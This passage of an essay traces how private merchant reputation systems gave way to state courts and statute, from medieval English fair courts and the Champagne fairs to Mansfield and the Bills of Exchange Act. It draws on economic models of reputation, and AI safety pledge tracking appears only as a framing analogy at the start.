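# The shift from private reputation systems to state enforcement, and what it predicts for AI safety pledges

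## What private reputational order is and how states take it over

A private reputational order is a system in which people keep their promises because others will learn of a breach and refuse to deal with whoever committed it. A merchant who ships rotten goods loses customers, and other lenders turn away a borrower who does not repay, without a court having to act. The legal scholar Barak Richman, in *Firms, Courts, and Reputation Mechanisms* (2004), describes the usual mechanism as a merchant community that punishes breach by denying the offender future business. Under state enforcement, a court or an agency can impose damages, a fine or a ban whether or not the offender cares about his reputation.

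Merchants, lenders and auditors once relied heavily on reputation, and the state later took over part of its role in each trade. Most scholars have therefore treated private orders as precursors to law that give way once reliable courts appear. Richman (2012) describes this view in *Norms and Law* and disputes it, because many such systems persist in developed economies with working courts.

The same disagreement now applies to artificial intelligence. An AI safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise about how it will test its models, what safeguards it will build or what limits it will observe. Outside groups called pledge trackers record and grade whether companies keep their pledges, much as a credit bureau records who repays, and a company that breaks a pledge has so far risked mainly its reputation. Laws now cover some of the same practices, so pledge tracking may last or may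 be a step toward legal requirements.

### The four jobs

In any reputation system, someone must set a standard so that people know what counts as a breach. Someone must also record how members behave and share that record with the people who may deal with them next. Those people must then punish offenders by refusing to deal with them.

Setting the standard for what counts as a broken promise is harder than it looks. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a seller who agrees to deliver fresh fruit at seven in the morning. The fruit arrives on time but in poor condition because the truck's cooling unit broke down. If the two sides agreed only on a price for good fruit, the seller has broken her promise and her reputation may suffer. If they also agreed on a lower price for damaged fruit, she has kept her promise, and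 her reputation suffers only if she refuses to refund the difference. So even people who never intend to sue have a reason to write clear terms, because the terms determine when a disappointed buyer may fairly walk away.

Recording can be very informal. The ranchers of Shasta County, California, studied by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, relied on gossip, and each decided for himself how to treat a bad neighbour. At the formal end of Richman's scale, a company called Seafax compiles the payment histories and credit records of fish buyers so that wholesalers can decide whom to sell to. Seafax is a record-keeper, a private body that collects and reports how others have behaved. Punishment is equally spontaneous in both cases, since nobody orders a fish wholesaler to turn a bad payer away.

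*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how much traders need to know about each other's past conduct for reputation to keep them honest. In the model, no two traders meet twice, and each knows only his own past dealings. Every trader therefore cheats at every opportunity, since nothing he does today can affect how others treat him later. The model then adds a private judge, called the law merchant after the customs and quick procedures that medieval traders used in their disputes. (Historians disagree about how far those customs formed a separate body of law.) Before a deal, a trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other side has any unpaid judgment on file. If the other side then cheats him, he may pay a second fee to complain. The judge awards damages, which the cheater is free to ignore. But an unpaid award stays on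 file, and traders who find one do not trade honestly with that person.

That is enough to sustain honest dealing, provided the fees are low relative to the profits of trade. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out that the arrangement uses little information. A trader does not need his partner's whole history, only whether the partner still owes anything for past cheating, so a cheater who pays what he owes has a clean record.

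People would most like to leave refusing to deal to somebody else, because it can mean giving up a profitable trade. In the theory, a merchant who breaks a boycott is usually boycotted in turn. But the other jobs have the same problem. A victim who documents a fraud has already lost his money, and the effort mainly protects strangers. A trader who checks a partner's past also helps everyone else that partner might have cheated. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, the judge hears complaints only from traders who paid to ask about their partner beforehand, so traders help the community by protecting themselves.

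### When a promise holds

The logic fits in one line. Let g be the extra gain a trader makes by cheating once. Let v be the value to him of each later deal, with one deal in each period, and let p be the chance that later partners learn of the cheating. Finally, let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next period compared with the present one. Cheating does not pay when

g ≤ p × v × d/(1 − d)

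The right-hand side is the future business he puts at risk. A deal in the next period is worth d × v to him today, the one after that d² × v, and so on without end. The sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d). Multiplying by p turns the loss into an expected loss, because he loses the business only if word gets out.

Suppose a cloth seller can make an extra £30 by shipping bad cloth once. Each later deal is worth £10 to him, and he weights the next period at d = 0.9. Then d/(1 − d) is 9, so his future trade is worth £90, and whether he ships the bad cloth depends on p.

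| Chance that partners learn (p) | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90 | £30 | Yes |
| 0.5 | £45 | £30 | Yes |
| 0.33 | £30 | £30 | Only just |
| 0.25 | £22.50 | £30 | No |
| 0.1 | £9 | £30 | No |

The chance that the news spreads falls from the top row to the bottom one, while the seller's character and the cloth stay the same. When that chance drops to about one in three, the promise is no longer worth keeping.

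Biologists and mathematicians who study cooperation among strangers have found a threshold of the same form. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) modelled a large population in which people decide whether to help others at a cost to themselves, and searched every combination of behaviour and social norm within a certain class. Cooperation based on reputation lasts only if the chance of knowing another person's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped. The condition in Milgrom and colleagues also fits the formula, with p equal to 1 because a trader who asks the judge always gets a true answer. In their most demanding example, cheating brings in seven times the profit of an honest deal, an extra gain of 6, and consulting the judge takes a third of each deal's profit. The cost of record-keeping comes out of v,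 which leaves two-thirds. With d at 0.9, v is multiplied by 9 to give 6, just enough to deter cheating.

The other two terms can also make a promise fail. If the cloth seller's weight on the next period drops from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because he may soon retire, then d/(1 − d) falls from 9 to 1. Even with p at 1 he now risks only £10, and he cheats. A last deal that both sides can foresee does even more damage. He will cheat on it, so he has no future trade to protect in the deal before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal back to the first. MacLeod notes that people in experiments do not reason quite that far back and tend to cooperate early and defect near the end.

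As for v, a seller needs some profit to lose. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, future deals are worth nothing to him, and no amount of publicity will keep him honest. Fierce competition can therefore weaken the incentive to maintain a good reputation.

### How word fails to get round

In practice, most of the problems are with p. The legal historian Emily Kadens makes the fullest case for this in *Cheating Pays* (2019). She argues that the theory implicitly assumes that victims discover the cheating, that they are willing to punish it, and that the resulting reputation is clear. Each assumption can fail. A buyer may never notice that a sack is slightly light. If she does, she may let it go because complaining takes effort or she has nobody better to buy from. Merchants in nineteenth-century Mexican California, for example, often left cheaters unpunished when they could not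 easily replace them. If the buyer does complain, other customers with no grievance may vouch for the seller, whose reputation is then mixed but not necessarily bad.

The formula assumes that partners who learn of a breach will refuse to deal, so p must cover every step that leads to a refusal. Suppose the victim of the bad cloth notices half the time, speaks up half the time when she notices, and her hearers believe her and act on it in four cases out of five. The effective p is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. The seller's expected loss is £18 against a gain of £30, even though no single step is especially unlikely.

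Reputation deters small frauds least. A theft of £30 that everybody hears about costs the seller £90. Giving short weight worth £2, with a one in fifty chance of discovery, costs him £1.80 on average, so he gains 20p. He can repeat it with every customer who doesn't check and deal honestly with those who do. If somebody catches him, he can apologise for the mistake and make up the difference.

Kadens describes the real case of Francis Newton, a London grocer. In May 1622 the Court of Star Chamber found him guilty of cheating on the weight of his goods and containers for nearly ten years. It fined him £1,000, an enormous sum, and made him confess before his own guild. More than 100 people had given evidence in the lawsuits about him, gossip had reached the countryside, and nearly everyone in the trade knew his record. Yet merchants went on selling him expensive goods, fathers went on sending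 him their sons as apprentices, and when he died in 1630 he left a going concern in the middle of London. The reputation system failed because people who knew his record still dealt with him. One case can't show how common this was, and Kadens chose it because it left more than 500 pages of transcribed documents. But Newton traded in a close network with a strong guild, conditions that ought to have kept him honest.

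Cheats can also tamper with the record itself. In *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019), Kadens stresses how easily a cheat with a good cover story can confuse what others know about him, so that even the close-knit merchants of early modern London could not keep track. This matters for any record-keeper that gets its information mainly from the people it reports on.

### What the state can take over

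A legal penalty punishes cheating whether or not later partners refuse to deal with the cheater. But someone still has to discover the cheating, and a lawsuit has to be worth the trouble, which is why Kadens doubts that courts do much better than gossip against small frauds. Courts can also strengthen the effect of reputation. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that the law shapes behaviour partly by producing information about people and organisations that others then act on. In the formula, a trial can raise p as well as add a fine.

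So the state need not take over all four jobs at once, and what happens to a private order depends on which ones it takes over. Four outcomes are worth distinguishing.

In **absorption**, state courts or legislatures adopt rules that a private community already followed. Judges then apply the community's standard, and court officers collect the debts. English merchant law is the classic candidate.

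**Regulation of the record-keeper.** A private body still collects and shares the records, and private parties still refuse to deal with people who have bad ones. The law regulates how the body does its work, for example by requiring accuracy or letting people dispute what is in their files. American credit reporting developed in this way.

In **replacement of the private overseer**, a public body takes over the checking and disciplining that members of a trade used to do themselves, while the trade stays in private hands. American auditing is an example.

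Some private systems survive with public backing. They keep most of their jobs, and a court or regulator stands behind them in case their own penalties fall short. Diamond dealing and the nuclear power industry have both kept such systems. These are easy to mistake for pure reputation systems, because a trade's tribunal may look much the same with or without a court behind it until someone ignores its ruling. Richman separates private arrangements that work in the "shadow of the law", such as ordinary commercial arbitration, where a court will enforce the result, from "order without law", which relies only on shunning and other private pressure.

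Perez and Karassin (2020), in *Public and private interactions in global environmental governance*, offer a similar classification, with five forms of interaction between public and private regulation: incorporation, facilitation, abstention, substitution and suppression. Incorporation resembles absorption, and facilitation resembles public backing. *Disaggregating public-private governance interactions*, a study of European Union policy on organic farming and biofuels, looks separately at standards, procedures, supply chain signals and incentives to comply. It found that the relation between public and private rules differed across these features and changed over time. A state can therefore absorb a trade's standard while the trade's record-keeper stays private, and even an arrangement that looks settled may later change.

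## Merchant law in England, from fair courts to statute

Lords, towns and kings ran the courts at medieval English fairs, so most historians now reject the beginning of the familiar account, in which merchants made their own law and enforced it in their own courts. The account holds up fairly well in its later part, in which the king's judges took over merchant law in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and Parliament wrote it into statutes at the end of the nineteenth.

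### The courts at the fairs

A medieval fair brought traders together for a few weeks, many of them strangers. A seller who had not been paid needed a ruling before the buyer left, so whoever held a fair usually held a court there too. In England this was called a piepowder court, probably after the dusty feet of travelling traders. The right to hold the court came with the royal grant of the fair.

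The best records come from St Ives, a village in Huntingdonshire whose Easter fair was among the largest in thirteenth-century England. In *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, Sachs (2002) concluded from court rolls written between 1270 and 1324 that the abbot of Ramsey was in charge. His abbey had held the fair by royal grant since 1110. The abbot appointed the steward, the bailiffs and the clerks, and the watchmen were unfree men who owed him service. His officers seized the goods of defendants who failed to appear and jailed others, and the fines went into his treasury.

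Merchants did decide cases. In 1311 the court had to settle whether servants could swear an oath to prove that goods belonged to their master. It called together all the merchants of the fair, English and foreign, "to whom judgments belong according to the law merchant". This doesn't show that the merchants governed themselves, because the people who attended the abbot's ordinary manor court nearby also gave its judgments, and many of them were unfree tenants. Sachs concludes that the fair court was a lord's court like any other, except that most of its business was commercial.

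Parties who settled privately were also subject to the abbot's authority. They needed the steward's permission to settle, and he could charge for it. Sachs found only one clear case of private arbitration in the published records, from 1287, and the defendant in that case had to pay 12d. to cover both sides' fines. A merchant unhappy with the court could take its judgment to the king's judges, as Simon Dederic of Guisnes did with a St Ives judgment in 1315.

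The abbot's bailiffs, rather than the threat of a boycott, made people pay these judgments. Sachs found no trace of organised shunning of the losers, and some defendants appear in the rolls repeatedly, so they had evidently gone on trading. Merchants must have been slower to give credit to a known thief, but the court rolls would not show that.

### Speed and proof

These courts gave merchants a quicker hearing and a better chance of proving a debt. In the king's central courts, which applied the common law, a man sued for a debt could often escape through "wager of law", swearing that he owed nothing and bringing a set number of people to swear in his support. Cordes (2003), in *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria*, points to an exception in *Fleta*, an English law book of about 1290. By royal favour, a merchant suing in a town or a market could bring his own proof that the debt existed.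 At St Ives in 1291, two parties disagreed about whether to try a claim for breach of contract by oath or by an inquest into the facts. They let the merchants decide, and the merchants chose the inquest.

The oldest known work titled *Lex mercatoria*, Latin for "law merchant", is a short treatise of about 1280 that survives in a Bristol town book. Its author calls the common law the mother of the law merchant and lists three differences between them, all concerning speed or evidence. Cordes found nothing in it about sales, partnerships, banking or insurance, the subjects one would expect a law of commerce to cover. The law merchant was also not reserved for merchants. Kadens points out in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that local people who sued in a fair court used the same procedure as the great international traders.

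The procedure was also crude in some ways. In 1293 William Martin was sued at St Ives for £11 that he owed to a London cloth merchant. Two days after the first hearing he produced what he said was the Londoner's written receipt, although the Londoner was sixty miles away. The plaintiff called it a forgery and asked for a jury. Martin replied that nobody could challenge another man's deed, the court agreed, and the plaintiff paid a fine for making a false claim. Sachs thinks the receipt was almost certainly forged, and that Martin took the risk because he knew the rule would protect him.

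Small towns offered similar justice on market days. Davis's *Market Courts and Lex Mercatoria in Late Medieval England* examines several of these courts in East Anglia. At Newmarket, whose rolls cover 1399 to 1413, starting a claim cost a creditor two or three pence. A contested case took between six and twenty-one weeks, which was slower than the same-day justice of legend but tolerable for traders who came back regularly. More than a third of the claims ended with the court giving the two sides permission to settle. When the court did decide, it found for the creditor five times as often as for the debtor. These courts earned their lords little, and Davis thinks some lords offered them mainly to draw traders away from competing towns.

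### The fight over merchants' cases

Several of the small courts lost most of their business in the fifteenth century. The market court at Thetford in Norfolk sat forty-two times in 1436–37 and five times in 1479–80. At nearby Hingham the number of claims fell from about eighteen a year in the 1420s and 1430s to four or five in the 1460s. Trade had shrunk, and at Thetford the townsmen were also steering cases to a borough court they controlled. Under a rule from the late thirteenth century, debts above 40 shillings already went to the royal courts. Much of the early movement away from merchant courts was therefore from one public court to another.

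Disputes over foreign trade increasingly went to the High Court of Admiralty. The court had begun with cases about the sea, and its judges had trained at university in Roman and church law. Under Henry VIII it gained authority over all trade disputes that involved foreigners, and according to Cordes the merchants were quite content with it. The common-law judges were unhappy with it and issued orders forbidding it to hear particular cases. They also judged contracts made abroad by accepting the fiction that the foreign port a plaintiff named lay in the London ward of Cheap.

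In 1608, during this quarrel, Edward Coke, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, stated that merchant law was part of the common law. The statement had an immediate use, because if the merchants' rules already belonged to the common law, common-law judges had the authority to apply them and merchants did not need Admiralty.

The other side answered that merchant law was universal. Around 1619 the lawyer Sir John Davies called it "one and the same in all Countries in the World". He was defending King James I, who wanted to tax foreign trade without Parliament's consent. The common law stood in the king's way, so it helped to argue that some other law governed trade. The merchant Gerard Malynes made a similar claim in a popular 1622 handbook, in support of Admiralty. Kadens has found one earlier statement of the idea, by a royal chancellor in 1473, but nobody seems to have taken it up.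 The idea of a single ancient law shared by all merchants therefore comes largely from two advocates in an English dispute about power.

After the common-law judges won, merchants had to bring their customs to courts that did not know them. *The Law*, a lecture Irvine (2001) gave as Lord Chancellor, describes the result. A merchant who relied on a custom had to prove it as a fact, much as he would prove that he had delivered the goods, and had to show that it was immemorially old and confined to a particular place. Even if he succeeded, the finding settled only his own case. The next jury could hear different witnesses and find the opposite, so traders could not look up their legal position in advance.

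### Paper that could change hands

The rule on transferring debts shows how a custom made its way through this system. If Adam owed Beth £30 and she passed the debt to Carl, Carl could not sue Adam under the common law, because Adam had promised him nothing. Merchants badly wanted Carl to be able to sue. Beth could then pay him with Adam's written promise instead of coin, Carl could pay somebody else with it, and the debt would begin to work like money.

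The paper was usually a bill of exchange, a written order telling someone in another place to pay a stated sum. *According to the law of merchants and the custom of the city* (Moore, 2016) reconstructs the most famous early case. In December 1435 the agent of Elias Davy, a London cloth dealer, raised £30 in Bruges from the agent of the merchant John Burton. In return he gave a letter asking Davy to pay the money to Burton, or to whoever brought the letter, in London the following March. A grocer called John Walden brought it, Davy refused to pay, and the case came before the London Mayor's Court in 1436.

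In one record of the case, Walden, as bearer of the letter, stands in Burton's place "according to the law merchant and the custom of the city of London". But the suit was in Burton's name, and a second record calls Walden Burton's attorney, so he may only have been collecting the money for him. Some historians have read the first record as full recognition that a bearer could sue, but at most the case shows a city court, under royal supervision, enforcing a practice that the common law did not recognise.

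Common-law judges began to accept merchant custom as law in the second half of the seventeenth century. Irvine credits a 1666 decision with the change. In a 1695 case, merchants testified that everyone in the trade allowed three extra days to pay a foreign bill, and the judges accepted that custom as law.

The judges were less welcoming to the promissory note than to the bill of exchange. A bill of exchange is an order to a third person to pay, whereas a promissory note is the debtor's own promise. London's goldsmiths, who also acted as bankers, had made such notes common, and traders passed them around as they did bills. In *Clerke v Martin* (1702) a creditor sued on a note as if it were a bill. John Holt, chief justice of the King's Bench, rejected the claim. He objected that the goldsmiths of Lombard Street were trying "to give laws to Westminster Hall", where the judges sat. A lender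 could still sue for the money he had lent and show the note as evidence. Someone who had received the note from the lender could not, since he had never lent the debtor anything.

In a second case soon afterwards, Holt consulted London merchants, who told him that promissory notes had been in use for some thirty years and that they regarded them as bills of exchange. He still refused to treat them as bills, because a trader who wanted a transferable paper could write a proper bill. Parliament overruled him with the Promissory Notes Act of 1704, which made notes transferable in the same way as bills and let the new holder sue in his own name. The Act's stated purpose was to encourage trade.

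The episode matters for the idea of absorption because the custom did not become law until Parliament acted, even though it was well established and the chief justice knew it.

### Mansfield and his merchants

Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, was far more receptive. He regularly tried commercial cases with special juries of London merchants, who could explain the trade's practices to him, and his biographer John Campbell wrote that he invited them to dinner. In *Lewis v Rucker* (1761), he also talked to people experienced in settling insurance claims for goods that arrived damaged before working out how to calculate what the insurer owed.

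Mansfield's colleague Francis Buller later complained that earlier judges had handed all the evidence in commercial cases to juries, which produced no settled principles. Mansfield still relied on the jury's knowledge, but his real innovation was to turn its finding into a rule. Once the judges had accepted a custom, it bound later courts, and nobody could bring evidence against it.

*Edie v East India Company* (1761), a case about transfer, shows how strictly he meant this. A holder had signed a bill over to a man named Ogilby without adding the customary words "or order". Ogilby passed it on, and the company refused to pay the new holder. The jury heard evidence of what merchants took the omission to mean and found for the company. Mansfield and his colleagues ordered a new trial because earlier decisions had settled that a transferable bill stayed transferable without those words. Mansfield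 admitted that he should not have let the jury hear evidence of custom.

Absorption therefore gave merchants a predictable rule but reduced their power to change it. Before 1761, they could tell a court what their practice was, and a jury could act on it. Afterwards, a change in their practice could not alter the rule unless a judge or Parliament agreed. Mansfield thought the trade-off worthwhile, saying in 1774 that in commerce it mattered more that a rule was certain than which way it went.

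Mansfield also extended transferability. In *Miller v Race* (1758), a robber stole a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper later accepted it in good faith for full value. Mansfield let the innkeeper recover the note's value, because people treated banknotes as cash, and cash would be useless if everyone who took it had to investigate where it had been.

Mansfield believed that he was applying a universal law. In *Luke v Lyde* (1759), French raiders had captured a ship on its way from Newfoundland to Lisbon, 17 days into a voyage of about 21, and an English privateer had recaptured it. The owner of the cargo had to give up half its value as a reward for the rescue, and the court had to decide how much of the £150 shipping charge he still owed. Mansfield first halved the charge to £75, because half the cargo's value had gone. He then allowed the shipowners 17/21 of that, about £60 14s.,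 for the part of the journey they had completed. He supported this with maritime laws from ancient Rhodes to Louis XIV's France, which in his view all agreed. Cordes compares this with a competing rule, under which the owner paid half the charge on the rescued goods however far the ship had got, which would have come to £37 10s.

Mansfield may also have taken less from outside the common law than is often supposed. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, follows the legal historian John Baker, who showed that much of the supposed incorporation turned principles that common-law juries had long applied by common sense into settled law. On this account, the merchants' rules were already part of the common law, as Coke had said, but they were left to jurors' common sense, so nobody could look them up.

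### The codes

By the late nineteenth century, the trouble was the number of court decisions on bills of exchange. Traders could point to the commercial codes of continental Europe and India, and the Associated Chambers of Commerce pressed for a similar code at home. The Chambers and the Institute of Bankers paid for the drafting. The lawyer Mackenzie Chalmers wrote the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, which gave the rule on transfer its final form. A bill made out to a named person is transferable unless its wording forbids it, which puts the result in *Edie* into statute. The holder may sue in his own name, and a holder who takes the bill honestly and for value is protected against most defects in its history. Promissory notes follow broadly the same rules.

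In *Bank of England v Vagliano Brothers* (1891), Lord Herschell held in the House of Lords that a judge applying a code should begin with the words of the Act, without "roaming over a vast number of authorities" to discover what the law had been. Judges were now three steps removed from the merchants of 1436, separated from them by the statute, the decisions it replaced and the juries those decisions had relied on.

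Chalmers also drafted the Sale of Goods Act 1893, but that Act owes more to judges than to merchants. In *English Commercial Law*, Thomas describes sale as an area of law that took shape late and sees the Act as a codification of older legal doctrine. Kadens found that Malynes's early merchant handbook covered bills, insurance, shipping and banking at length but made only scattered remarks on the sale of goods. She has found no medieval or early modern handbook with a body of customary sales rules for long-distance traders.

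Both Acts preserve the rules of the common law, "including the law merchant", except where the new text displaces them. Baker (2014), in *‘Law Merchant’ as a Source of English Law*, observes that few modern writers have thought it worth asking what this means. Rogers (2009), in the *Conclusion* to his history of bills and notes, blames much of the mystery on grammar, since "merchant" is a noun used as an adjective and placed after the word it modifies. In ordinary English the phrase means "commercial law", which makes Coke's statement much less surprising.

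Some merchant practices never became statute, and the courts still enforce standards that merchants set. In a letter of credit, for example, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right shipping documents. No British statute sets out the rules for these letters. The International Chamber of Commerce, a private body, has published standard rules since 1933, and banks around the world write them into their contracts. When the House of Lords faced a new question about letters of credit in 1983, it used those rules as a guide.

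### Champagne and its judges

The evidence so far has come from England, but Milgrom and colleagues set their model of the private judge at the fairs of Champagne in France, the centre of Europe's international trade for much of the thirteenth century. They argue that such judges let trade flourish there without state enforcement of contracts.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reexamined the historical evidence and found public courts nearly everywhere. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, from village courts to a high tribunal at Troyes. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

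Foreign merchants also had some choice of court. Town courts heard their cases, and a priory or an abbey took over for certain days of certain fairs. The priory's court at Provins was quick and cheap, and so popular that it sat until midnight on its last day, before the count's judges resumed in the morning. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition encouraged fair judgments. But all the competing courts had public authority behind them.

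The counts did use exclusion as a punishment, as reputation systems typically do. In 1242–43 men from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, and the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. In the 1280s the wardens threatened to shut out everyone from Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant. But a ruler's government made these threats and could enforce them at the gate, so no merchant had to give up a profitable deal to carry them out.

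The fairs also declined when public policy changed. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, and the tax yield of five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 by 1298–99. Edwards and Ogilvie trace both the success and the decline of the fairs to the rulers' policies. They reject the usual explanations, such as the opening of sea routes and the growth of the Italian cloth industry, partly because the timing does not fit.

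This evidence removes the model's best-known historical example. It does not refute the model as theory, since, as Almendares notes, the model starts by assuming that effective enforcement does not exist.

### Was there one law merchant?

Historians have been just as skeptical of the wider claim that merchants across medieval Europe shared a single body of customary law. The phrase *lex mercatoria* seems to have been peculiar to England, and medieval writers used it almost entirely to refer to procedure. Even official texts that mention it leave room for local rules. Edward I's 1303 charter to foreign merchants ordered speedy justice according to the law merchant, but it required contract disputes to be settled by the customs of the fair or town where the contract was made. At St Ives, Sachs found references to the law merchant but no sign that people in court saw themselves as part of a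 tradition reaching beyond the village.

Kadens adds that merchants had little need for such a law. Until about 1150 most long-distance traders sold directly to consumers, often in simple exchanges completed on the spot. As trade grew more complicated, merchants could rely on a developed commercial infrastructure and on local governments that protected their rights.

*Spontaneous Order & the Law Merchant* summarises the legal scholar Leon Trakman's version of the defence, in which merchants learned over centuries to govern themselves through contract, good faith and approved custom. *The Law Merchant as a Distinct Body of Law*, an early twentieth-century note in the *St. Louis Law Review*, makes a more concrete argument. It argues that the same traders moved from fair to fair and helped to judge cases at each, so it would be "preposterous" for them to enforce one principle at Bristol and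 another at Ypres.

The records show that customs differed, and they outweigh that reasonable guess about how uniformity might have arisen. A stronger defence of uniformity is that the differences were minor. Dyble traces this defence to William Mitchell, who won a Cambridge prize in 1903 for an essay on the law merchant, and to the legal historian Harold Berman, who relied heavily on Mitchell in the 1980s. Mitchell admitted that the law merchant was vague and varied from place to place, but insisted that its leading principles were the same everywhere and that merchants had created important new ones, such as insurance and the transferable bill.

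Dyble accepts much of this, including that merchants created new principles and that some spread across borders. But he objects that Mitchell treated a process that lasted many centuries, and was still unfinished at the end, as proof that a complete system had existed at some point. Calling the differences within medieval merchant law "minor" is also questionable. In 1936 a Harvard law professor quoted Mitchell approvingly on these minor differences, then complained that modern nations disagreed about fundamentals, such as whether a buyer owns goods before delivery. He gave no reason why the medieval differences should count for less.

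Foster's *Foundation Myth as legal formant* suggests moving past the debate over whether the law merchant existed by asking how uniform and how law-like each part of commerce was. Rules about sales and partnerships were probably a loose collection of local customs. Maritime rules may have been more uniform. Banking practice was international, because it came from a connected group of financiers across western Europe. This fits the English evidence well. The transferable bill was the merchant practice that English law most visibly adopted, while the sale of goods, where shared custom was weakest, left the fewest traces of merchant origin.

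Kadens (2004) argues in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* that merchant customs worked inside a framework of official authority so basic that they might have failed without it. This complicates economic accounts in which state courts displaced a merchant order, such as Masten and Prüfer's (2014) *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, which links the change to the costs and risks of long-distance trade. Public courts already operated at St Ives and in Champagne in the thirteenth century.

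A smaller claim holds up. English judges and legislators absorbed particular merchant practices, such as the three days' grace on foreign bills and the transferable promissory note, one at a time over more than two centuries, and Holt resisted. Merchants lost much of their say over what counted as a breach, first to judges and then to Parliament, but the evidence from the fairs indicates that they had never had a stateless system of enforcement.

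## Why public courts took over from merchant communities

Public courts already sat at the medieval fairs, so enforcement did not pass from merchants to the state at a single moment. Masten and Prüfer describe the change as movement along a scale from community to state enforcement. The fair courts were nearer the community end than the royal courts because their limited jurisdiction made them depend more on merchants' opinions of each other. Economists and historians have offered three main reasons for the movement. States may have grown stronger or wanted control of trade, the cost of keeping every trader informed may have become too high, or trade may have shifted towards deals that reputation protects poorly.

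### Stronger states

The argument from state power has two versions. In one, merchants had good courts of their own, and rulers took over their cases because they wanted to direct trade. Kadens summarises one such account, in which new nation states ended the merchants' shared law in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries by imposing commercial statutes. In the other version, royal courts improved until merchants preferred them.

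Kings do not seem to have been eager to enforce merchants' contracts, however. An English legal treatise of about 1188 explains that the king's court does not usually protect private agreements. Royal judges showed little interest in contracts before the fifteenth century, though they dealt with land, crimes and injuries throughout this time. Masten and Prüfer therefore argue that the state could have enforced merchants' contracts long before it did. They also doubt that state courts became much cheaper or more effective over the period, which the friendlier account of the shift requires.

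In the seventeenth century, common-law judges and Admiralty, both royal courts, competed for merchants' cases. Their quarrel helps explain which public court won, but does little to explain why public courts took over from merchant communities.

### The price of staying informed

Milgrom and colleagues see running costs as the weakness of a private system. In their model, a private judge charges for queries and complaints, and can only keep a record of unpaid awards. The judge keeps traders honest if they follow a simple rule. A trader with a clean record queries the judge, deals honestly if both sides have asked and both have clean records, complains if cheated, and pays if he loses. Each step is worth his while only if the damages are large enough to deter cheating and justify a complaint, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay than leave the trade.

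One of their numerical examples, restated in pounds, shows how narrow the gap can be. An honest deal earns each side £10, and cheating an honest partner earns £30. A query costs £5 and a complaint £10. Half the value of any damages is lost in payment, as might happen if a merchant had to sell land quickly to raise the money. Traders value £1 in the next period at 80p now.

Damages must cost a cheat £20 to cancel the extra £20 he gains by cheating. His victim receives £10 of that, which just covers the cost of complaining. If the cheat refuses to pay, he loses all his later trade. Each later deal is worth £5 to him after the cost of the query, and together they are worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times that, or £20, so he is only just willing to pay the damages.

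If the query costs £6 instead of £5, the cheat's later trade is worth £16, so he will not pay £20 to keep it. His victim expects no payment and therefore will not spend £10 on a complaint. Without a complaint, the judge records nothing, and the cheat's next partner finds no record of the cheating. The £1 increase makes the arrangement fail, even though the judge is as honest as before.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge, who might threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader bribes him. The threat can fail if traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later deal. A trader then does better to refuse and skip the deal, and the judge loses his fee. It is harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid judgment, because the cheat and the judge both gain. Milgrom and colleagues describe this as probably the most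 difficult problem and do not solve it.

When the private system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for complaints or damages. The only remaining cost is the query, which every trader pays for on every deal. If the state can seize a debtor's goods or jail him, a trader no longer needs to query his partner's record. In the example, this saves each side £5 out of every £10. The total saving rises with the volume of trade, which grew substantially in the late Middle Ages. On this view, private enforcement was possible, but state enforcement cost less. The argument assumes that public courts cost about as much to run as private judges, that governments can collect the taxes to pay for them without much waste, and that corruption does not cancel the saving.

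The Champagne fairs fit this account badly. Milgrom and colleagues say that merchants there did not need to make queries because the authorities, who were the count's officials, controlled who came in. Anyone a merchant met at the fairs could be presumed to have paid whatever he owed. If entry controls already made queries unnecessary, a state would have saved merchants little by abolishing them. Queries would have been a greater burden once merchants traded at many places and had to learn about conduct in each, but the model, as Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge, does not cover trade beyond a single centre.

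### When distance makes trade valuable

In 1991 the economist Oliver Williamson criticized the private-judge model for not explaining which kinds of trade suited such a system or why it broke down. Masten and Prüfer set out to answer him with a model in which only the trade changes, while the courts and the merchant community each remain as effective as before.

Imagine traders spaced evenly around a circle with a circumference of 2, so no two are more than 1 apart. The distance between two traders, X, can represent physical distance or differences in language, knowledge or the goods they sell. This distance affects three things.

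Traders who are closer together are more likely to meet. The chance is proportional to e^(−X), where X is the distance between them, so a trader is about 2.7 times as likely to meet someone next to him as someone on the far side of the circle.

The value of a deal is e^(vX), where X is the distance between the partners and v is the rate at which value changes with distance. Distant deals are worth more than local ones if v is positive, because distant partners have things that neighbours lack, and less if v is negative, perhaps because roads and seas are dangerous.

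After each deal, both traders also report how the other behaved. The farther a third trader is from the person who made a report, the less likely he is to hear it. If someone cheats a distant partner, his own neighbours will therefore probably hear nothing about it.

In the model, no two traders meet twice, so a victim can punish a cheat only by warning others. The cheat's next partner refuses to trade with him if the news has reached that partner, and the punishment ends after that one period.

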